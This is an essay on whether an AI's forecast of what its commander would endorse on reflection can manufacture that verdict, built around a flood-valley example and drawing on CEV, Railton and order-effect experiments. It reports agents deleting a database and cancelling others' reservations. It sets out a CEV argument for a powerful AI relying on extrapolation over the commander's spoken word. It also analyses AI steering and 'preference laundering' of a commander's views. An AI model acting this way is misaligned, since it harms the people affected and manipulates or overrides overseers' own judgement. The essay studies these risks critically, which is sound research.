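# Self-Fulfilling Forecasts of What an AI's Commander Would Endorse on Reflection

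## The commander, the predictor and the reflective verdict

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true partly because somebody made it, announced it or acted on it. An AI's forecast of what the person it serves would endorse after thinking a matter through can be self-fulfilling, because people's conclusions can depend on what they read and in what order, and the AI may be choosing the reading. This matters in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, because several well-known proposals for directing very capable AI systems rely on such forecasts.

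The *commander* is the person or body whose orders the AI has to carry out. The *predictor* is the same AI when it forecasts the commander's judgement, which it is assumed to do far better than any human could. The *reflective verdict* is what the commander would endorse after reflecting with more information, time and care. An *idealized reading* of an order takes it to mean whatever the commander would endorse on reflection, even where the literal words mean something else.

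### Orders and what they mean

Hardly anyone wants a powerful AI that follows instructions literally, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, reports a fairly clear consensus on this among technical researchers. His examples are King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold, and an AI agent in the racing game CoastRunners that learned to collect points by going in circles and never finished the race. Newer cases have higher stakes. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and deleted a company's database and its backups. Another got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions differ from what the person meant.

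Better wording does not obviously fix this. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mindless device that brings about any outcome its user can specify. The user's mother is inside a burning building, so the user specifies that she be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition still allows other bad outcomes, because the user's objections to them draw on everything the user cares about. Yudkowsky concludes that a genie is safe only if it shares all of the wisher's criteria of judgement, in which case the wisher can simply say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for."

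In a 2024 note he adds that the essay is about what an AI would have to value and makes no claim about what a superintelligence could predict. The problem of self-fulfilling forecasts remains even if the AI forecasts superbly and aims only to do what its commander would endorse.

A theorem also supports inferring what the commander wants rather than just following orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives a robot a series of orders. The human's preferences are a fixed list of weights, θ. The human knows θ but sometimes orders the wrong thing, and the robot has to infer θ from the orders. Let Δ be the extra reward the robot can expect from choosing its own action instead of obeying. If the robot averages over the possible values of θ, given every order so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward, then Δ ≥ 0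 in every round. This is because the ordered action is always among the robot's options. The robot departs from it only when another action has a higher expected reward, and blind obedience is the best policy only if the human never errs.

The guarantee depends on the robot having the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omits something the human cares about disobeys more than it should, and can do worse than a robot that just obeys. The guarantee also assumes that the human knows θ from the start and that the robot's actions can't change it. But a commander who has yet to reflect may not know what they would endorse, and an AI that tries to predict their verdict may influence it.

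Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, ranks how far an AI might go beyond the literal words of an instruction. At the lowest level, an AI told to cure cancer may propose a plan that removes the tumour and kills the patient, because it does not take into account that anyone would object. At a higher level, it has a psychological model of what the user wants. Near the top, it detects when a fact the user doesn't know might change the user's mind. At the top, it does what the user would have told it to do if the user had the AI's intelligence.

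Current designs stop well short of that. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's Claude models to take requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A model should consider the deeper goal behind a request, but if the user wants a bug fixed in a way the model disagrees with, it should voice its concern and then try to fix the bug the user's way.

The idealized reading belongs near the top of the ladder. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between humans and AI, includes a table of Gabriel's possible targets and describes this one as what a person would want "if I were rational and informed". Researchers would have to apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe, according to the table, so somebody or something has to choose the filter.

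### Defining the target by reflection

The best-known version of the idea is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's usage, Fred's *decision* is box A but his *volition* is box B, because he would have asked for B had he known. Giving him box A would comply with his request without helping him. Yudkowsky advises anyone who finds a genie's bottle to lock it away unless the genie attends to volition as well as decision.

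Fred needs only one fact, but harder questions call for new skills, moral argument and perhaps years of growing up. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that derives a volition from a person's present mind the *dynamic*, and he uses *distance* for how hard the result would be to explain to the person as they are now. Between human friends he accepts only short distances, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. He does not apply this rule to genies. He thinks a genie would be no help to Fred if it explained why his wish was dangerous and then granted it because Fred told it to stop answering back. On this view, as the servant grows more powerful, the commander's spoken word counts for less and the servant must rely more on the extrapolation.

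CEV proper applies the procedure to all of humanity, extrapolating what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. It acts where those wishes converge, and Yudkowsky proposed a measure called "spread" for cases where the extrapolation is unpredictable. He meant CEV as a starting procedure that could replace itself with whatever humanity turned out to want. Combining billions of volitions adds difficulties, but a self-fulfilling forecast can arise with only one commander and one order.

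Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, turned a similar thought into a definition of utility. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a post from his blog on AI control, he supposes that some function U, which assigns a number to every possible world, describes his preferences. He cannot write U down. So he defines it at one remove:

U(w) = how good he would judge the world w to be, after idealized reflection.

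An AI would then take the action a that makes the expected value of U(w), given that it does a, as large as possible. Christiano points out that this leaves two things open: what probabilities to put on the possible worlds, and what exactly "given that it does a" means. He therefore offers a parallel definition for actions:

U′(a) = how good he would judge the action a to be, after idealized reflection.

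With U′, the reflecting person also works out the open questions. The reflection must be good enough to follow an action's consequences, but Christiano thinks it need only be as wise as the AI. A consequence that the AI cannot anticipate could not have guided its choice.

Philosophers and alignment researchers call this family of approaches *indirect normativity*, a term from Nick Bostrom. These approaches specify an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of writing the values out (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise goal of this type that was "not terrible", meaning that it does not obviously lead to terrible consequences when an AI pursues it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the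 control problem.

These definitions depend heavily on the word "would". U and U′ refer to a process of reflection, but the formulas don't specify what goes into it or in what order. This hardly matters for Fred, because the diamond is in box B however he finds out.

### The valley case

Suppose a governor orders an AI to "deal with the flood-prone valley as I would endorse on reflection." The two options are to relocate the villages or to build defences, and the two bodies of evidence are a dossier from the engineers and testimony from the residents. The probabilities below are assumed for the sake of argument.

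| How the governor reflects | Endorses relocation | Endorses defences |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' dossier first, then residents' testimony | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Residents' testimony first, then engineers' dossier | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| No help from the AI | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both reading orders leave the governor with the same information, and nothing is false or left out. A *reflective path* is the sequence of facts, arguments, experiences and pauses through which a person reaches a verdict. The governor's verdict is *path-dependent*, meaning that it differs between paths that end in the same knowledge. Specifying that the governor is "fully informed" therefore doesn't determine which verdict the governor would reach. There may be no single reflective verdict in this case.

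The predictor has these numbers. If it forecasts relocation and puts the engineers' dossier on top of the pile, it will be right four times in five. If it forecasts defences and puts the residents' testimony on top, it will be right seven times in ten. If it does not intervene, either forecast has an even chance of being right. The predictor can therefore build up a respectable record with either answer, and an auditor could learn rather little from that record about what the governor wanted before the AI got involved. The robot in Milli and colleagues' model could not do this, because θ was already fixed and the robot only had to find it.

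### Four ways to touch the verdict

A forecaster can affect the verdict in at least four ways, and reading order is only one of them. A safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

The AI might never speak to the governor. It could simulate the governor reading the two documents and act on the result. But it still has to present one document first, and most simulations that begin with the engineers' document will favor relocation. By choosing the order, the AI decides which reflection counts as the governor's, without affecting the real governor's thinking. Yudkowsky saw this as a temptation for programmers. He warns that calling a procedure a volition-extrapolating dynamic does not make it one, and that searching through acceptable dynamics for one whose output they like is gerrymandering. He would allow the programmers about three tries, but a capable predictor could make thousands.

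If the AI tells the governor "On reflection you would choose relocation", the governor may stop reflecting, because the system is nearly always right. Yudkowsky guessed that a CEV which argued with people, or even displayed its reasoning, would hurt them, and he wanted one that would "shut up and help". The *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, by contrast, says that an AI that thinks a missing fact might change the user's mind should warn the user rather than act on its own guess about what the user would have said, unless there is strong reason to trust its model. But it also says that consulting the user about advanced extrapolations is risky, and gives the example of an AI that reports that a superhuman version of the user would want the user to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, then asks whether that seems a valid argument. Checking the forecast with the commander can change the commander,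 while keeping quiet means acting on a forecast the commander has had no chance to reject. I see no general reason to think either course is safer.

The valley's numbers describe influence through what the commander reads. Besides the order, the AI may control the selection, the summaries and the timing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model

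 which understands a person's values, biases and emotional weak points can work out which arguments and framings will move that person. The paper calls the gradual version "preference laundering": the system's own objectives end up inside the user's preferences, while the system appears only to serve them. The valley case does not even need a hidden objective. An AI with no stake in relocation still has to put one document on top.

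The AI can also act first and let the governor reflect later, on a world the action has changed. For example, the AI might begin moving families out while the governor is still reading. Two years later, the school has closed, the younger villagers have jobs in town, and the governor sincerely approves. If the AI had started building a flood wall instead, the governor might have approved of that just as sincerely. Yudkowsky faced a related problem with CEV. CEV involves predicting what people will come to value, but its own output would be one of the main forces shaping that future. In 2004 he was still looking for an order of evaluation that would keep this from becoming an infinite recursion.

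*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes evaluating a course of events τ partly by D(τ; θ_T), the person's dissatisfaction with τ as judged by θ_T, the preferences they have at the end. The motive is reasonable, since people do regret things they once wanted and come to affirm things that felt like sacrifices at the time. But the course of events also helps form the preferences used to judge it. On this measure alone, an AI could score well either by handling the valley better or by causing the governor to mind the outcome less.

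All of these are *steering*, in the neutral sense of influencing which verdict the commander reaches. Much steering is harmless, and some of it is part of a good adviser's job. A *manufactured verdict* is one that the commander reaches because the AI selected the path leading to it. The governor who reads the engineers first, signs the relocation order and defends it in good faith from then on may not realize that reading the other pile first would probably have led to the other decision.

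Can the AI avoid choosing the verdict, when even its silence affects how likely each outcome is? And what rule could stop it from creating the verdict it was supposed to predict?

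## Why a reflective verdict can depend on the route taken to it

If every way of reflecting led the governor to the same verdict, the order in which the predictor stacked the documents would not matter. The valley case assumes that the order can change the verdict. That assumption needs an argument, because the valley's numbers are only an illustration.

### What path-dependence means

Let s be the person at the outset, p a reflective path, and V(s, p) the verdict that s reaches by following p. Some ways of changing a person's mind, such as a blow to the head, are not reflection at all, so assume there is some set of admissible paths. (Who may draw up that set is a separate question.) Now compare only the admissible paths that end with the same information. The verdict is path-independent if

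V(s, p) = V(s, q) for every two such paths p and q,

and path-dependent if even one pair disagrees.

People are not perfectly predictable, so V(s, p) is usually a set of probabilities rather than a single answer. In the valley case, those probabilities depend on the reading order. This dependence differs from random variation. If the governor had a 0.55 chance of endorsing relocation after either order, the outcome could still vary with mood or luck, but nobody could affect that probability by changing the order.

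Path-dependence also differs from ignorance. Two governors may disagree because one has read only the engineers' documents and the other only the residents', and they may agree once they swap. With path-dependence, both have read everything and still disagree, and there may be no further fact that would bring them to agree.

A verdict is path-dependent if different paths of reflection would lead to different conclusions, so a change of mind along a single path does not establish path dependence. The governor might lean towards relocation on Monday and defences on Friday, but if every path ends in the same place, the verdict is path-independent. The verdict of a governor who decides on page one and never wavers can still be path-dependent, if another path would have led to a different one.

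The order in which the governor reads the dossier and the testimony can affect the verdict only if the governor reasons imperfectly or if reading changes the weights the governor gives to safety and to keeping communities together. After reading both, an ideal reasoner would assign the same probability to a flood, P(flood | dossier, testimony), whichever came first. If the governor reasoned this way, had fixed weights, and always chose the option that scored best, the same information would always produce the same choice.

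Suppose the governor starts with a weight of 0.5 on safety and 0.5 on community, and chooses relocation if the weight on safety ends up above 0.5 and defences if it ends up below. The first document read moves the weight on its own concern 40% of the way towards 1. The second moves the weight on its concern only 20% of the way, because the governor's views have begun to set. If the governor reads the engineers first, the weight on safety rises to 0.7 and then falls to 0.56, which means relocation. If the residents come first, it falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.44, which means defences. If the second document moved the weights as much as the first, the last one read would decide the outcome instead. The governor has not believed anything false or made a logical error in either case.

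### No stored list of values

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues that people may lack the fixed values that would make the route their reflection takes irrelevant. He is examining a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which had been roughly his own best guess about the nature of value. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have the right attitudes towards it after some idealizing procedure.

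Under idealizing subjectivism, a reflective verdict is correct because the procedure produced it, so there is no independent truth for a path of reflection to get right. If reflection instead detected values that were already there, we could in principle grade paths by their accuracy, as we do clocks.

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" into a slot for its utility function. Clippy's behaviour reveals this goal but doesn't determine it. Its programmers could make Clippy much cleverer and better informed, and check the slot after each change to make sure the goal was still the same. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot. They have a tangle of beliefs, desires, intuitions and habits of thought, which reflection is supposed to make coherent. "Let the governor reflect, but don't change the governor's values"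 is therefore not a clear instruction, because reflection has yet to produce the values the AI is supposed to preserve.

He allows that the missing slot may be a real point of dispute, and I think much of the argument depends on it. The robot in Milli and colleagues' model could outperform plain obedience because the human had such a slot, θ. If real commanders have something like θ, a verdict that changes with the reading order is just a measurement error, and a good enough predictor could correct for it.

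The order in which people read and experience things may affect where their reflection ends up. Carlsmith imagines someone who will eventually learn every fact, read every novel and have every relevant experience, and suggests that a different order might lead to very different values. He gives an example from ordinary life, in which a person meets Suzy, a crypto enthusiast who loves Stoic philosophy, follows her to Delaware for her medical training, and ends up with Seneca on the shelf and libertarian friends. The example is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the person who never meets Suzy may also never read Seneca and so may know different things.

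Asking what a fully informed version of a person would want may not remove the dependence on the route, because equally informed versions might want entirely different things. Joe Carlsmith imagines one such version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. They compute something he can't explain to the present Joe, and he says it probably isn't conscious. He also says that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. It is unclear whether he is right by the present Joe's standards or has gone badly wrong.

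Learning more facts may not resolve conflicts between basic values. Carlsmith appeals to a thought associated with David Hume, that you can't work out what to want for its own sake from facts about the world. If so, a governor who knows everything about the valley still has to weigh a small chance of drowning against the certain loss of a village.

### The novel, the machine and the brainwashed convert

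Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert them too. Should their idealized reflection include reading it? Beforehand, they might call the book brainwashing; afterwards, they would call it a more compelling vision of life. Carlsmith adds a case about machines that induce bliss. People who spend time in them come to see that time as the highest good, because their brains receive very strong reward signals of the same kind that they get from travel, good food or love. If someone who currently cares more about other things used a machine, they could be discovering how good bliss is or acquiring an addiction that they will endorse.

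These cases concern what the path includes, whereas the valley case concerns its order. A defender of full information could insist that the altruist read the novel, since skipping it leaves something unknown. But order could still affect the verdict, because an altruist who reads it at eighteen may respond quite differently from one who reads it after thirty years of looking after other people.

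The altruist can correctly forecast being converted by the novel or the machine, but Carlsmith argues that this doesn't settle whether to trust the later view. Similarly, if an AI truthfully tells the governor, "You would endorse relocation if you read the dossier first," the governor can believe it and still reasonably ask why the view formed by reading the dossier first should count.

Carlsmith thinks that asking people at the end of a path whether they approve of it is a weak safeguard, because "self-ratification is too cheap." If process X leaves you with values Y, you will approve of X because it led you to pursue what you now think is worth pursuing. Someone whom a brainwasher has turned into a paperclip maximizer can sincerely say that they have seen the light. It also wouldn't help much to ask whether the same technique could have persuaded the reader of anything at all, since the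 egoist novel may work only because of its content.

The governor has the same difficulty without any brainwashing. A governor who reads the engineers first is glad to have understood the danger before hearing any moving stories, while one who reads the residents first is glad to have learned about the people before seeing them as figures in a table. Either way, the governor endorses the process that led to the verdict, but what the governor wants done depends on which account came first.

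Self-approval is not a completely empty test, because some paths fail it. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and will prefer being married if they don't, so both choices fail. Several conflicting paths can also pass, as in the valley, and then the test doesn't help choose between them. An AI that wants to pass the test need only choose a path that will leave the governor pleased.

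Asking the governor beforehand which reading order they would trust may not settle the question, though the answer would at least not come from the order being judged. Carlsmith doubts that people have a settled answer. His example is Bob, who wants to set up a "moral parliament" to work out his values. The kind of parliament Bob designs may depend on the weather, his breakfast, or which books he has read and in what order. If we asked Bob which of these designs best represents his real plan, his answer might also depend on his breakfast.

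### Can one adviser appreciate every life?

Philosophers ran into a version of this problem decades earlier, when they tried to say what makes something good for a person. Actual desires seemed a poor guide. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. It seems natural to consider instead what she would want if she were fully informed.

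But a fully informed person has different needs from an uninformed one. If you want to see a film, it is good for you to look up the showing times, while your fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look. Peter Railton dealt with this difference by treating the informed self as an adviser. He imagines a person, A, and an idealized version, A+, who has full factual information and unqualified powers of thought and imagination. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ "would want his nonidealized self A to want." Metapsychology quotes this passage in its review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a collection of Railton's essays.

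The account works well if there is one A+ with one opinion. In 1988 the philosopher David Velleman raised an early doubt, pointing out that how the same facts are represented can affect what a person wants. The governor could learn about the risk of a flood from a percentage, a map or a photograph of the last flood, and the requirement of "full information" doesn't specify which.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, went further and called the whole approach unworkable. In a LessWrong post that compares these theories with Yudkowsky's CEV, crazy88 and a co-author set out his reasoning. It rests on two claims:

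- You can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them.
- Experiencing one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias.

Together these create a problem for an adviser who tries out lives one after another. Someone who has just spent twenty years in a monastery will not experience life on a trading floor as someone without that past would. The most promising solution is to give the adviser amnesia after each life and restore all the memories at the end. But the adviser must then judge each life from memory, from a standpoint very different from the one they had while living it. Sobel doubts that this gives a fair view and suspects that the process might drive the adviser insane.

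I find the first of these objections more worrying than the second. Amnesia prevents one life from affecting the *experience* of the next, but it can't prevent all the lives together from affecting the final judgement. Another of Sobel's objections is an example. Having known near-perfect existence, the adviser may conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as we might think of ourselves after an accident that caused severe mental damage. The adviser would reach this conclusion because of the comparison, even though the ordinary life may be perfectly good.

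Sobel also has a simpler objection, "too many voices". The adviser's outlook changes over time, so there is really a series of advisers, who may disagree. Picking the adviser from one particular moment looks arbitrary.

Connie Rosati asked whether a single person could be such an adviser. Norlin (1995) explains her argument in a review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness does, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life, so an adviser who could appreciate both would need a personality that changed to suit each one, and would have no independent personality left to prefer one to the other. Norlin thinks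 Rosati has shown that this adviser is hard to imagine, but not that the adviser is impossible.

A governor with one valley to deal with doesn't have to compare every possible life, but a milder version of Sobel's second claim is enough to cause trouble. To understand what relocation would mean to families who have farmed the valley for generations, the governor might need to spend a month among them. After that, the governor may never again read the engineers' tables as an outsider would. A governor who starts with a month alongside the rescue crews may have the opposite problem.

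### What defenders can say

In *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986), Railton writes that we can't know in advance how determinately we can assess moral judgements. He also thinks that no one kind of life is likely to suit everyone. A defender of his account could therefore accept that some questions have no determinate answer. The account easily accommodates differences between people, since each person has their own A+, but path-dependence is harder to accommodate because it gives one person several A+s.

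The account has an advantage over a vague appeal to wisdom. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) describes it as the view that what is good for a person is constituted by natural facts independent of anyone's opinion. How the governor would respond to the dossier and then the testimony is such a fact, but so is how the governor would respond to them in the reverse order. Both facts are objective, yet the governor could endorse a different project in each case.

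Another defender, Beaulieu, answers Rosati more directly in a 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. One of Rosati's complaints is that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, and so can't properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are already part of their motivational system, so the informed self can draw on them when judging what kind of person to be. That seems right, and it helps when the ideals are firm, but it doesn't tell us which route to take if someone has conflicting ideals or picks up new ones on the way.

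Norlin suggests a different retreat. Rosati might be able to accept the result if "full information" meant everything the person is *capable* of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. This gets rid of galaxy-sized advisers and fits the governor much better. But it also makes the route harder to ignore, because a reader with limited memory and attention can't hold both documents in mind at once. By the time they read the second, they have only an impression of the first.

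The most practical defence of CEV comes from crazy88's post. Theories like Railton's try to define what is good for someone, so they need a plausible answer in every case. CEV is meant to help an AI find out what is good for people with reasonable accuracy, so it can be useful even if it sometimes fails. I think this is a fair point, and it means CEV has a much easier standard to meet. But the defence works only where there is something to find out. If the governor has no settled values on the question, choosing relocation can't be excused as a slightly inaccurate estimate of them.

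### Do the paths meet in the end?

Perhaps the governor's two paths would converge if they went on longer. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that, apart from obvious missteps, people end up in much the same place whatever order they read, learn and reflect in.

Reflection leads a person to a single verdict only if every path it could take settles down and all the paths settle in the same place. Paths can each settle without settling in the same place, as in Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and keeps going. The share of red balls settles in every run, but at a different level each time, and every level between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The early draws matter a great deal because each one makes further draws of its colour more likely. Reflection could work like that if a person's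 first convictions determined which books they read next and whose arguments they took seriously.

Reflection could also bring different paths closer together. If each further round shrinks the disagreement between two paths by some fixed proportion, the starting point eventually has almost no effect on the verdict. This might happen if people return to their early judgements and weigh them afresh, or if there is a moral truth independent of anyone's attitudes and careful reflection tends to find it. Idealizing subjectivism denies that there is such a truth, so a subjectivist who expects convergence has to explain it by human psychology. I know of no a priori argument that could settle whether paths converge, and how strongly order affects real people is a question for experiment.

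Even real convergence may come too late. The governor's chance of endorsing relocation differs by 0.5 between the two reading orders. If each month of discussion closed a tenth of the remaining gap, the gap would still be about 0.14 after a year and would take 22 months to fall below 0.05, and the next flood may come before then. An AI that acts on the verdict it expects discussion to converge on also has to know what that verdict is, and the governor can't check that.

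Defining your values by reflection also requires choosing a procedure for that reflection. Suppose someone defines your values as whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. He hopes, without much confidence, that a wide range of procedures might give similar answers.

If all the procedures led to the same verdict, the predictor could no longer choose the verdict by choosing among them. That would remove the problem in the valley case, but it wouldn't show that the verdict was good. Carlsmith imagines an idea so captivating that it takes over every version of Joe on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. All the paths would then lead to the same verdict, but one might still want to say that something had gone wrong.

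### Acting on what the paths share

A more modest reply is that the paths needn't agree on everything. Few of Carlsmith's possible idealized selves are likely to want to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as they can, and none of the remotely plausible ones want to torture cats. If he did those things, he would be making a mistake by the standards of all of them. He notes that many useful concepts are vague, and that there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly who qualifies. He also suggests that any of these selves might make a better world than he would without reflecting further.

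So an AI could act on whatever nearly all admissible paths support. Suppose that, in either reading order, the governor almost certainly ends up wanting flood sirens before the next rainy season. The AI can then install the sirens without having to choose between the paths.

This works only if the agreement covers the decision at hand. In the valley, both paths reject doing nothing, but the order to deal with the valley requires a choice between relocation and defences. The AI also has to be able to act on what the paths agree on without influencing what they leave open. Sirens probably wouldn't influence that choice, but new pumps might, because they would make defences cheaper and relocation look wasteful. The AI also needs to have examined a wide enough range of paths, since agreement between two of them is weak evidence about the thousands it never tried.

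*Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) gives a reason to expect disagreement on the big questions in particular. Its example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, good relationships and intellectual stimulation, and cares strongly about the environment. If she were fully informed and perfectly coherent, she might become a conservationist in Rangat, a climate scientist in New York, a green-tech investment banker in Brussels or an eco-terrorist. Each life satisfies her starting desires in different proportions, and some of these ideal versions of Greenie would find each other repulsive.

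Horne objects to favouring the ideal self closest to the actual person, because it is unclear whether to measure closeness by the number of desires preserved, their strength, how long the person has had them, or something else. There may well be ties on any of these measures. Horne also objects that the actual self has no special authority here, because its ignorance and confusion were the reason for idealizing.

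The ideal selves could vote instead. crazy88 proposes something similar for CEV, inspired by Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model. The proposal is to simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and let a selection of them vote and trade. No version has to live several lives, so none needs amnesia. But if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, as crazy88 observes, most of the randomly selected voters could be insane.

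The valley shows how much the selection matters even when everyone is sane. Suppose a share q of a large parliament of governors read the dossier first and the rest read the testimony first. The expected vote for relocation is

0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.5q.

Relocation wins if q is above 0.4 and loses if it is below. Splitting the seats equally between the two reading orders would give relocation 55% of the vote, but the governor's values provide no basis for an equal split.

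Horne is fairly confident that some voting procedure could overcome the technical problems, but thinks the result would be too remote from people's actual motives to influence them much. Horne prefers to let the actual person survey all their ideal selves and give one of them authority over their life. The governor would then choose between the self who relocates the villages and the self who defends them. Horne accepts that this settles the matter only if the person would respond to the candidates in a determinate way. But the governor can't meet them all at once, and may favor whichever one speaks first.

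## Experiments on how far verdicts can be moved and forecast

The valley case matters in practice only if the governor's verdict changes with what the governor reads and the AI can forecast how. Psychologists have plenty of evidence on the first condition and less on the second.

### Order and wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave hypothetical moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, varying which dilemma came first. The order shifted the judgements of all the groups by similar amounts, even though philosophers ought to be hard to sway this way because judging examples is part of their job.

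The follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether the earlier result arose because the philosophers answered too fast or knew too little about those particular dilemmas. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Each read two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into its path, and in Drop, someone uses a lever to drop a person there. Half the participants were asked to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

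On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The rating of Push hardly changed, at 5.5 when first and 5.2 when second. People who had just condemned the shove seem to have carried some of their disapproval over to the switch. As a result, 45% of participants rated Push and Switch the same if they read Push first, compared with 24% if they read Switch first. The order effect was no smaller among philosophers, including those who claimed expertise on these cases or said they already had a stable opinion.

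Reflection doubled the median time people spent on the first dilemma, from 49 to 98 seconds, and lowered the share who rated their two cases alike from 54% to 39%. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that it narrowed the gap in ratings between the two orders of presentation.

Wording had an even larger effect. In another set of dilemmas, a disaster threatened several hundred people, and participants chose between saving a fixed number for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Among the philosophers, 32% gambled when the options mentioned how many people would "be saved", compared with 79% when equivalent options mentioned how many would "die". Among the other academics, the share who gambled rose from 43% to 83%.

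One defence is that the readers responded sensibly to the wording, since "200 people will be saved" could mean *at least* 200, which makes the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts presumably knew the numbers were exact, and that if the wording explained the effect, the effect should have been just as strong in the second dilemma, but it was weaker. They leave open whether the pattern could be rational for some other reason.

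The order effects on individual cases are not quite path-dependence, because someone who rates Switch first hasn't yet read Push. A better test is a question that everyone answers after reading both cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the principle that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after reading Switch first, against 46% after reading Push first. In the follow-up the figures were 59% and 62%, and the confidence interval ruled out a gap as large as the original in the same direction. Among non-philosophers the figures were 51% and 58%, a small difference in the opposite direction to the prediction.

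There is good evidence that the order in which people consider cases affects their judgements of those cases, and much weaker evidence that it affects the principle they hold at the end. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says later work has confirmed the order effects on philosophers' judgements of cases. That confirmation does not support the failed result about principles.

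The *choice* of examples did affect how many philosophers endorsed one principle. Among those who had read Drop, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way to help others is morally better than doing it impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. An AI that picks the governor's examples may therefore have an influence that it would not get from reordering them.

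### Defending answers they never gave

A person can also sincerely defend a verdict they never reached. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people walking through a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page of the questionnaire. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed versions of those statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale state monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

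Participants failed to correct about half the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three raters who didn't know which answers had been altered judged that 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when participants had chosen the very end of the scale, they didn't notice 31% of the reversals.

Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. The researchers deceived people about their own answers, while the governor in the valley case reads nothing false. Choice blindness still weakens the natural safeguard of asking the governor to justify the verdict, because fluent reasons for relocation don't show where the verdict came from.

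The 2012 participants learned about the trick immediately, so the experiment could not show whether their new opinions would have lasted. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) delayed the explanation by a week. In their first experiment, 140 people recruited on a Swedish university campus rated political proposals on a tablet. The software moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read the displayed answers back, and the other half also had to explain them.

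Participants accepted 52% of the false answers. When they rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, they had switched sides from their original answer in 73% of the cases where they had accepted a false one. A week later, the figure was 41%. For answers the software had not changed, the figures were 11% and 12%.

These percentages exaggerate the effect of the trick, because people who accepted a false answer had been less confident of their original one and might have been easier to move anyway. The fair comparison is between all the answers the software randomly chose to alter and all those it left alone. By that measure, a single false report moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes, and by about 5 points after a week.

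Explaining the false answer increased the immediate shift away from the original view, by nearly 10 points among accepted answers. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the main findings. An AI that asks the governor to write down reasons for a provisional verdict may therefore make the governor more attached to it, though the exercise may also expose a bad argument.

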